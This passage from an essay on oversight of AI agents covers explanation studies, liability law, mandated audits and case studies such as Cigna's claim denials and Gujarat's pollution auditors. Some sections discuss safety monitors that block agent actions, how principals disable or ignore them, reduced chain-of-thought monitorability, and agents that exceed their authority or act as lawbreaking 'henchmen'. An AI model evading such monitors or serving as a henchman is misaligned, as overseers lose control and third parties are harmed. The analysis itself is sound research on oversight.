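Other studies had similar results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system that explained its diagnoses lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI system's two most likely answers helped when the system was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of a problem without seeing the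 system's answers.

Some explanations do help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) calls the research mixed and cites a study in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI system was unreliable. The highlighted routes through mazes also helped, because anyone could see where a wrong route crossed a wall. A diagram of who must pay if the supplier fails would help Ruth more than a paragraph on why the agent considered the guarantee reasonable, because she could check the diagram against the contracts rather than just decide whether to trust it.

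### Advice that comes too early

Accurate information that people fully understand can still lead to worse decisions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show this in *Does AI Help or Harm?* with a model in which a person receives AI advice, decides how much more to investigate, which takes time or effort, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting that time or effort, because other people usually see only the decision.

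In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients of three kinds. Leaving a patient untreated is worth zero.

| Patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 |
| Mildly ill | 30% | 1 |
| Would be harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 |

Without advice, the doctor runs tests and treats about 23 per cent of patients. Her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient, and subtracting 0.244 for the burden of testing leaves 0.120.

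Now suppose an AI system identifies every severely ill patient with certainty. The doctor treats them all and stops testing the rest, because finding the mildly ill patients is no longer worth the effort. Her decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3, or 0.300 per patient, about 17.6 per cent less than before. The doctor is better off, because she gets the full 0.300 without the effort of testing. The mildly ill patients she would have found by testing are worse off, because they go untreated.

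The advice does harm because it settles the question that made testing worthwhile and leaves a less valuable one open. This cannot happen when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, because there is only one question. Chen and colleagues prove that in such cases advice never lowers the average quality of decisions if the person responds to it rationally. With more possibilities, advice can also shift attention from serious cases to routine ones, though in their example this reduces the value of the decisions by less than 1 per cent.

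As advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better, because the advice may discourage people from investigating before it is good enough to replace their own investigation. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower the quality of decisions. When advice is too hard to interpret, people ignore it and investigate for themselves, but they may stop investigating once they can understand it easily.

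The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. Suppose Martin does read his reports, mainly because he fears a collapse, and while reading he notices that the agent pays suppliers late. If he then gets a reliable alarm for dangerous guarantees, he loses his main reason to read and stops. His fund is safer and he saves an hour a week, but nobody notices the late payments. So premise (2) is wrong in another way, because a reporting tool can reduce an overseer's reason to look as well as increase it.

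### A monitor that works without attention

The hardest case for premise (2) is a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by itself. Claude Code's auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, and it needed no attention from them. If a monitor had blocked every unlimited guarantee that Martin's agent tried to sign, his fund would have survived even though he left the reports unopened and had no more reason than before to read them.

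One could reply that premise (2) covers only tools that explain or report, and that a blocking monitor does neither. This saves the premise but undermines the conclusion, which lists only incentives, liability and mandated review as remedies for lack of interest, when a blocking monitor would be a fourth.

A better reply is that the monitor still depends on someone's interest, but at a different time. Someone has to install it, decide what it should block, keep it on and act on its alarms. This takes much less interest than reading every report. By Martin's own estimate of the risk, the expected cost of a collapse is $1,000 a year, far too little to justify $10,000 worth of reading. A monitor that would prevent four collapses in five is worth $800 a year to him. If installing it takes an hour of his time, worth $200, he should install it.

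He may not keep the monitor, however. If he spends 15 minutes on each false alarm, at a cost of $50, 16 false alarms a year use up the whole benefit. If there are more, he would rather switch the monitor off. Many users of Claude Code did much the same with permission prompts.

A principal with no stake would not spend even the first hour, and one with a negative stake might spend an hour removing the monitor. Martin, for example, would not want a monitor that blocked his profitable late payments. An alarm that requires a response is even easier to defeat, because he only has to ignore it. Barings similarly failed to act effectively on its auditors' warning about Nick Leeson.

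Someone also has to check the monitor. If it never recognises a certain kind of dangerous contract, a principal who relies on it will see no alarms and conclude that all is well. Testing it with a few planted contracts would reveal the gap, but this takes some of the time and attention the monitor was supposed to save.

### When the vendor switches it on

Someone other than the principal can install the monitor. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour in all outside use of Astra where the model operates other software, and says this takes significant computing power. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Customers who would never have spent an hour setting up a monitor now have one without making any decision.

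Defaults suit indifferent principals particularly well. Martin doesn't read his reports because leaving them unopened takes no effort, and for the same reason he will probably leave a default monitor switched on. The vendor supplies the interest he lacks, presumably because it would lose customers if its agents ruined them. This is the best evidence against the claim that tools cannot make up for a lack of interest. But the protection still depends on the vendor's interest, and it lasts only as long as the vendor has a reason to provide it. The vendor pays for the computing power and may lose customers if its monitor blocks too much harmless work.

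A default monitor is also limited by the information it receives. OpenAI says the monitoring it provides to customers parallels its internal system, which reads the model's chain of thought. Astra's lower monitorability could therefore weaken the protection of customers who don't know what a chain of thought is.

The vendor's monitor also looks mainly for agents that exceed their authority or work against their users, which a faithful agent doesn't do. Martin's agent signed the guarantee while doing what he asked. The vendor could block all unlimited guarantees, but some customers may have good reasons to sign them, and the vendor doesn't know which funds could survive paying one. Martin could tell the vendor whether his fund could, if he were interested enough to think about it.

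The late payments are harder to fix because Martin profits from them. The vendor could easily write a rule requiring payment within 30 days, but the rule would protect suppliers, who pay the vendor nothing, at the expense of Martin, its customer.

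## Liability: changing what the principal stands to lose

Liability can raise a principal's stake by making him pay for some of the harm to other people. If Martin had to pay for his suppliers' losses, he would have a reason to want a rule that protects them. Liability wouldn't change his ability to read the agent's reports, and whether he then opened them would depend largely on how the law treats what he didn't know.

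### Three rules for one harm

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Martin's agent has begun to pay suppliers late. As before, the delays would earn the fund $60,000 and cost outsiders $400,000, and a $20,000 audit would catch them in time. Auditing, and stopping any delays, costs the fund an average of $26,000, which is the price of the audit plus a tenth of $60,000. Doing nothing costs outsiders an average of $40,000, so the audit is worthwhile overall. But this Martin cares only about money, and the law could treat him in several ways:

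- Strict liability: he pays for the harm whether or not he was at fault.
- Negligence: he pays only if he took too little care. Here, the court counts failing to audit as too little care.
- Liability for knowledge: he pays only if he knew about the delays and let them continue.

| Rule | Average cost to Martin without an audit | Average cost with an audit | Does he audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20,000 | No |
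| Strict liability | $40,000 | $26,000 | Yes |
| Negligence | $40,000 | $26,000 | Yes |
| Liability for knowledge | $0 | $26,000 | No |

Under strict liability, finding the delays saves Martin $400,000 in compensation and loses him $60,000 in profit, so his stake is $340,000. Under liability for knowledge, his stake is minus $60,000, because he pays nothing while he stays ignorant and has to give up the profit once he knows. Even a free audit would cost him $6,000 on average, and he would pay up to that amount to prevent one. With no liability at all, he would at least have no reason to avoid the truth. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this reward for ignorance, but only for people who already strongly suspect the truth and act to avoid it.

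Strict liability doesn't fix every lack of interest either, because the principal still has to believe that he might face a claim. Martin will pay for the audit only if he thinks the chance of delays is above about 6 per cent. If years of good returns have convinced him that it is one in ten thousand, he will put the expected cost of a $400,000 claim at only $40.

### What a court expects people to know

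According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), negligence is the usual rule for accidents, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities. Liability therefore often depends on whether a court treats failing to look as negligent. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) studies people who don't know whether their activity is dangerous, can pay to find out, and then decide how careful to be.

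*Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) summarises his results. Strict liability gives people the right incentive to find out about risks and to take care. Negligence can do the same if the court treats a failure to obtain worthwhile information as negligent in itself, or if it expects the care that someone with that information would have taken. Negligence does not give the right incentive if the court asks only whether people took enough care given what they knew.

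Martin could exploit a rule of this last kind. Without an audit, his only protection against delays might be to forbid the agent to change any payment terms, which could cost the fund $50,000 in lost flexibility. Since the expected harm is only $40,000, a court might agree that an owner who knew no more than Martin had no reason to impose the ban. He would then owe nothing, although a $20,000 audit would have prevented the harm. A negligence rule can therefore reward an owner for staying ignorant, even if the rule doesn't refer to what the owner knew.

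A court can also require an audit that costs more than it saves. Suppose the audit would find the delays only half the time. The audit, the lost profit and the remaining harm would then cost $43,000 on average, more than the $40,000 of harm without an audit. Under strict liability, Martin would sensibly skip it. But if a court still insisted on an audit, he would pay for one, because he would then owe nothing for delays it missed, and his own average cost would fall from $40,000 to $23,000. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) describes a similar argument that Louis Kaplow and Shavell made in 1992. Under a negligence rule, people who meet the required standard escape liability, which can give them too much reason to acquire information.

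### When nobody could have found the problem

Ruth would probably miss the delays even if she read every report. Under strict liability, she could reduce her expected costs by hiring someone like Martin to do the audit. Liability can therefore add capacity, as long as the principal has the money and someone is able to do the work.

Even if no auditor could find the delays, strict liability would affect whether Ruth uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns her $30,000 a year more than a human manager who pays on time. Under strict liability, she would owe an average of $40,000 in compensation, so she would go back to the manager. Under negligence, she would owe nothing, because no reasonable check would have found the delays, and she would keep an agent that does more harm than good. According to *Liability Rules in Principle*, however, neither kind of rule reliably produces the best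 levels of care and participation, even in theory.

Some dangers of a new technology become apparent only through use, so discouraging its use can keep them hidden. Goeschl and Pfrommer model a technology that may be harmful, where nobody can tell until enough people have used it. Early users bear the expense of the experiment, but everyone benefits from what it reveals. Strict liability may deter so many early users that nobody finds out whether the technology is harmful. In that case, a carefully designed negligence rule can do better.

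This could justify a more lenient rule for some early uses of AI agents, but the model assumes that any harm becomes public once enough people use the technology. Suppliers who are paid late by forty different companies may never discover that one agent is responsible, so society could bear the harm without learning from it.

### Insurance can make ignorance attractive again

Most firms insure themselves against liability. If Martin's insurer charged him the same premium whether or not he audited, he would lose the stake that the law had given him. A discount for auditing would restore part of it.

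Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make people prefer ignorance even when information is free and insurers observe how careful they are. Suppose Martin pays a premium of $40,000 while nobody knows whether his agent is dangerous. If he investigates, there is a 90% chance he learns that it is safe and pays nothing. There is a 10% chance he learns that it is dangerous and pays $390,000 for precautions and insurance. Investigating would save him $1,000 on average, but an owner who dislikes risk might prefer to pay a certain $40,000.

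This happens only when the information would save the owner less than the owner would pay to avoid the gamble. In the late-payments example, an audit saves far more than that, so a rational owner would still do one. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe a policy that removes the gamble under strict liability. Everyone pays the same premium, and anyone who investigates and takes the extra precautions a dangerous activity needs gets a rebate for them. Their model assumes that courts and insurers can verify what precautions people took, which may be difficult when the precaution is reading an agent's reports attentively.

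### When looking creates evidence

Strict liability makes a principal pay regardless of what they knew, but usually only if someone else discovers the harm. Arlen (1994) pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that a firm's monitoring can create evidence against it.

Suppose a firm's agents commit ten offences a year, the authorities discover one in ten, and the fine is $100,000 for each offence discovered. The firm expects to pay $100,000 a year. Monitoring would let it stop two of the offences, but it would also leave records of the other eight that double the authorities' chance of discovering each one. The firm would then expect to pay $160,000, which is $60,000 more than without monitoring. Raising the fine to $1 million would make the firm even more reluctant to monitor, because monitoring would then add $600,000.

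In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee finds a related problem with products whose dangers nobody can know until some customers suffer harm. If sellers are strictly liable for that harm, they may test too little for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. They also have a reason to test too much in secret, so that they can withdraw or try to fix a harmful product before the public notices.

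One remedy is to reduce penalties for firms that search for offences and report them, but a reduction large enough to persuade a firm to report offences it has already found may be too small to persuade it to start searching. In the example, a firm that has already found an offence has a one in five chance of a $100,000 fine, so it would report the offence if the fine for doing so were slightly less than $20,000. But a firm that expected to pay almost $20,000 for each of eight offences would not have started monitoring. Monitoring would be worthwhile only if the fine for a reported offence were below $12,500, and lower still if monitoring itself were expensive.

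Some existing discounts are large enough to encourage firms to report their own offences. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a convicted company with no aggravating factors can reduce the bottom of its recommended range of fines by 95 per cent if it reports the offence promptly, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. But the discount doesn't cover compensation to victims, and a report may help them sue. Another remedy is to excuse firms that monitored properly, but courts then have to distinguish serious monitoring from a programme that exists only on paper.

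AI agents change this problem because many keep detailed logs whether or not anyone reads them. If the evidence exists anyway, a principal gains less by leaving it unread and more by deleting it or asking the agent not to keep it. A duty to preserve logs would prohibit this. But if liability also depended on what the principal knew, Martin would have a strong incentive to keep the logs without reading them.

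### Directors who fail to set up reports, or ignore them

Company law already has a rule for people whose job includes oversight. Caremark, an American health-care company, had to pay about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court approved a settlement and held that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure the company has a reasonable system for reporting problems to them.

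Delaware's Supreme Court later described two ways directors can breach this duty. They can fail completely to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In the story of the two owners, the first breach would leave even an expert with no record to read, and the second resembles Martin leaving his reports unopened.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how the first breach can occur in a company that produces plenty of information. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because directors must make their own effort to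 oversee the company's most important risk. The company's obligation to follow food-safety regulations and the managers' discussions of general operations with the board were not a substitute for that effort.

Both breaches require a lack of interest, even though the first seems to correspond to a lack of capacity. A board with no reports cannot find a problem, but it is liable only if it didn't make a good-faith effort to get them. The first breach therefore covers directors whose lack of interest left them without capacity. Directors like Ruth, who set up a system, read everything and misunderstood it, would normally not be liable.

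Directors seldom pay for these failures themselves. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a study by Black, Cheffins and Klausner that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors paid out of their own pockets. That study predates *Marchand*, and a lawsuit can still damage a director's reputation. The duty is also owed to the company, and it mainly concerns breaches of the law and risks central to the business. It might apply to a manager who runs a fund for 2,000 investors, if the fund is a Delaware company. But Martin owns his whole fund, so there are no other shareholders to sue him, and his suppliers could not sue under the duty.

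### Who should answer for an agent's actions

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, how much the agent must tell the user, and who should pay if someone is harmed. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to control a human agent, may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility would help a principal like Ruth, and liability would give Martin a reason to use it.

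Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) describe another gap in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many laws make liability depend on intent, but current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, so people might escape liability by using AI to do what they would otherwise do themselves. Ayres and Balkin want the law to apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use these systems. An objective standard would also make it harder for Martin to excuse himself by saying that he never knew what his agent was doing, but it would only get him to check on the agent if reasonable care included checking.

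*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues) proposes that the agent itself should refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It calls agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to their principals but not designed to obey the law. A faithful agent could be a henchman, since it might file false invoices if its principal asked and then describe them accurately to anyone the principal allowed to see its records.

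An agent that refuses to break the law will do so even if its principal takes no interest in its work. If Martin told it to reduce the fund's taxes by any means, it would not file false invoices, even if he never read a report. If the agent also explained its refusal, he would find it harder to remain ignorant of what he had asked for. O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to liability for principals, especially where liability is a weak safeguard. For example, legal immunities often protect governments and their employees from lawsuits.

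Ayres and Balkin place legal duties on people, while O'Keefe and colleagues want to impose them directly on AI agents, which they acknowledge would be a significant change. Imposing duties on agents seems better suited to clearly illegal acts that a principal would not want to discover. But it would not have saved Ruth and Martin's funds, because the guarantee was legal. It could also give principals a new excuse for not looking, since they might assume that the agent would have refused to do anything wrong. A court could prevent this by treating the agent's refusals as one safeguard among several, not as a substitute for the principal's own care.

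### What recent laws change

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective AI system even if it was not negligent. The directive also makes claims easier to prove, since courts may order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect in some circumstances.

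This gives vendors a stronger reason to make their agents safe, but it does little about a principal who fails to oversee one. The directive mainly targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not customers like Martin. It covers death, injury, and damage to individuals' property or data, but not purely financial losses such as the unpaid suppliers' losses. An agent that did exactly what its principal asked also may not count as defective.

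The proposed AI Liability Directive would have come closer to Martin's case. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to sue AI providers and users whose fault had caused harm. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output, a link victims may be unable to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Claims against careless users in the EU therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

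Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Martin could not escape a claim just by saying that his agent delayed the payments on its own. But the law doesn't make him strictly liable. A supplier would still have to prove the rest of the case, and Martin could still argue that he had not caused the loss or could not have foreseen it. His unopened reports would count against him if a court judged foreseeability by what a careful owner would have learned, but might help him if it looked only at what he actually knew.

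### Harm that never becomes a bill

Even strict liability fails if the principal can't pay. Suppose Martin's agent makes the late payments through a subsidiary that has only $200,000, and the law doesn't let the suppliers claim from the rest of the fund. He can lose at most $200,000, so his expected cost without an audit is $20,000, less than the $26,000 an audit would cost. He won't audit unless the subsidiary has at least $260,000 to lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and an agent that can set up forty companies could create it without anyone intending to avoid liability.

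A law could require the subsidiary to hold more money or buy insurance. Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims receive compensation, but it would get Martin to check only if his premium depended on what he did. Otherwise, the insurer would be the one that stood to lose money, and it would have to do the checking itself.

Victims also have to sue. If the $400,000 loss falls on 400 suppliers, each loses $1,000, which may be less than a lawyer's fee. Some may not know why the money was late, and others may not want to lose a customer. With a one in ten chance of delays, Martin will audit only if he expects to pay for at least 65 per cent of the harm. Between 15 and 65 per cent, he would stop the delays if he knew about them, but he won't pay to find out. Below 15 per cent, he would keep the delays going even if he knew. Class actions can help by combining small claims, as they did for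 the renters who sued RealPage, but that case took more than three years to settle, and a payout that distant may give a principal little incentive to read a weekly report.

### Blame for people who could not have prevented it

Liability can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the reputation of the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

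One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light had gone out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators thought this meant that the valve had closed. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators made mistakes, but they already had every reason to prevent a meltdown, and a harsher penalty would not have helped them discover that the valve was open.

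A firm could put Ruth in the same position by hiring her to approve several hundred contracts a week and making her responsible for any that go wrong. She would have a lot to lose but would be no better at recognising a dangerous guarantee. She might protect herself by refusing every contract she didn't understand, but the firm would probably replace her with someone who approved them.

Blaming Ruth would also weaken the firm's interest in oversight, because the firm could pass the loss on to her. The firm can hire auditors, buy better tools or slow the agent down, and she can't. Making the firm liable even when its reviewer made the final mistake would leave the loss with the party that can pay for more capacity. The firm could still discipline a reviewer who approved contracts without opening them, but it would need to know whether she had failed to look or had looked and failed to understand.

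## Mandated review and the motives of the reviewer

A law can get someone to read Martin's reports without giving Martin any reason to care about them. Suppose it requires every fund that uses an AI agent to hire a qualified reviewer, who checks the agent's new contracts each month. A reviewer who is as skilled as Martin and does the job properly will find the guarantee within an hour. Even a principal with a negative stake has to allow the review.

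The reviewer now needs enough interest to look carefully and enough capacity to understand what they see. A regulator can easily confirm that someone signed a form each month, but the signature doesn't show that they read the contracts.

Martin's own motives also matter again if he can choose the reviewer. Suppose he suspects the late payments, which earn his fund $60,000 a year. A thorough auditor charges $20,000 and would end them, while a careless one charges $2,000 and would notice nothing. Hiring either one satisfies the law, but Martin is $78,000 better off with the careless one. If he had nothing to hide and thought the risk was tiny, he would still choose the cheaper one.

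### Who picks and pays the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act divides human oversight between the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, so an agent that runs a private investment fund would probably fall outside these rules.

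Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

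The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee receive the results. The accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

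Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

| Form of review | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight under the AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | The organisation using the system | The same organisation, usually as employer |
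| Annual audit under Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| External assessment under the White House accord | Voluntary | The company | Presumably the company |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Voluntary pledges | The company decides whom to admit | Presumably the company, unless an outside body funds them |

In all four cases, the organisation under review has a large say in who reviews it. Illinois tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest by barring auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor. This presumably prevents auditors from owning the developer's shares, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though her own firm sells AI audits and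 so has an interest in the answer.

Only the AI Act's rules apply to organisations that use AI systems. The other three concern developers, and an audit of a developer's controls would not reveal that a customer never opens the reports it receives.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

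An internal Cigna spreadsheet attributed 121,000 denials in two months to one doctor. These would have taken her about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or about 8,000 hours, roughly four years of full-time work, at four minutes each. Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for a different task, deciding whether to approve expensive care in advance, according to a later article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Some Cigna doctors thought even four minutes was too short to do the job well.

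Cigna called the 2023 report "biased and incomplete". It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they determine whether Cigna pays and do not deny anyone care.

If the former employees are right, the doctors had the training to judge these claims but neither the time nor a reason to. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared cases. The company had little reason to slow them down. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the claims were worth, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay them. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the PXDX list would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per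 claim. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against PXDX denials, so most mistakes would go unchallenged.

One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose claim for a $350 blood test Cigna had rejected. The test had shown that he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer then examined his records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

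A single case selected by journalists cannot show how many of the denials were wrong. But the second Cigna doctor seems to have consulted the records, so haste may not be the whole explanation. That doctor, unlike the outside reviewer, worked for the company that would have to pay if the appeal succeeded. The Hospitalist reports that patients have since sued Cigna in California for failing to review their claims fairly.

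### The category that clerks could change

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third fell into the category for people with the most serious difficulties, and job centres offered them little. The program was supposed to advise the clerks, who could reject its decisions. Early figures showed that clerks did so in just under 1% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

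Eighty per cent of job centres thought that the system needed changing, and 44 per cent found it useless in their daily work, so the low rate of changes probably doesn't mean that the program was nearly always right. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG.

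Clerks finished sooner and risked nothing if they accepted the program's category, while changing it meant extra work and possible blame. The person who lost help because of a wrong category had no say in the clerk's decision. Clerks could therefore have known that a category was wrong and still had good reason to leave it unchanged.

People outside the job centres eventually ended the system. They did not have to choose between changing a person's category and pleasing a supervisor. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the scoring rules. The state's audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish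 the system.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Green argues that such policies have two flaws. The first is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. The second is that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The policies also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people who operate the algorithms.

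Suppose a program wrongly refuses 10 per cent of benefit claims. A legislature would not let it decide alone, but allows it on the condition that an official reviews each refusal. If officials catch nine errors in ten, 1 per cent of claims end in a wrongful refusal. If they catch one in twenty, the figure is 9.5 per cent, and the legislature has approved a system that it would have banned without the review.

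This argument is strongest when the requirement replaces a ban or a stricter rule. If the agency would have used the program anyway, a reviewer who catches one error in twenty does a little good, although the public may feel safer than it should.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the decision in writing and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The evidence would be of little use unless it came from ordinary working conditions, because a Cigna doctor given an hour and a patient's file might do very well in a laboratory test.

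The proposal also shifts the question of motive to the reviewer. The agency that wants the algorithm writes the justification, and someone has to be interested enough to read it critically. Most people won't be, but the Polish case suggests that a few organisations with expertise and a reason to object can be enough. Green's evidence and proposal concern governments, and a private owner like Martin would not normally have to seek public approval.

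Others share his doubts but still see a role for individual reviewers. A 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy regulator, describes common but flawed assumptions about human oversight and suggests practical safeguards, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess how well human control works, because oversight could otherwise make matters worse for the people it is meant to protect.

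### Who paid Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on reviewers' motives comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit an audit to the state regulator every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution.

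The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors worked in teams of four with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

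Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the others with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
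- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also arranged back-checks at some of its plants near the end of the second year. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit, where a plant passes without looking unusually clean.

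| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported readings as within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system cut this false reporting by roughly 80 per cent, narrowing the gap to about 5 points.

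Lack of skill cannot explain the false reports, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm, with the same equipment and training, was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system, which gave it different incentives.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage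 points, which could be due to chance.

The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, which showed that it would act on evidence. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

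The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying for a favourable report, and random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to cover the measurements. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it was introduced, the pollution levels reported by auditors in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. But accuracy pay began for all of these auditors at once, so another change at the same time might explain the jump.

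### When the auditor cannot measure the answer

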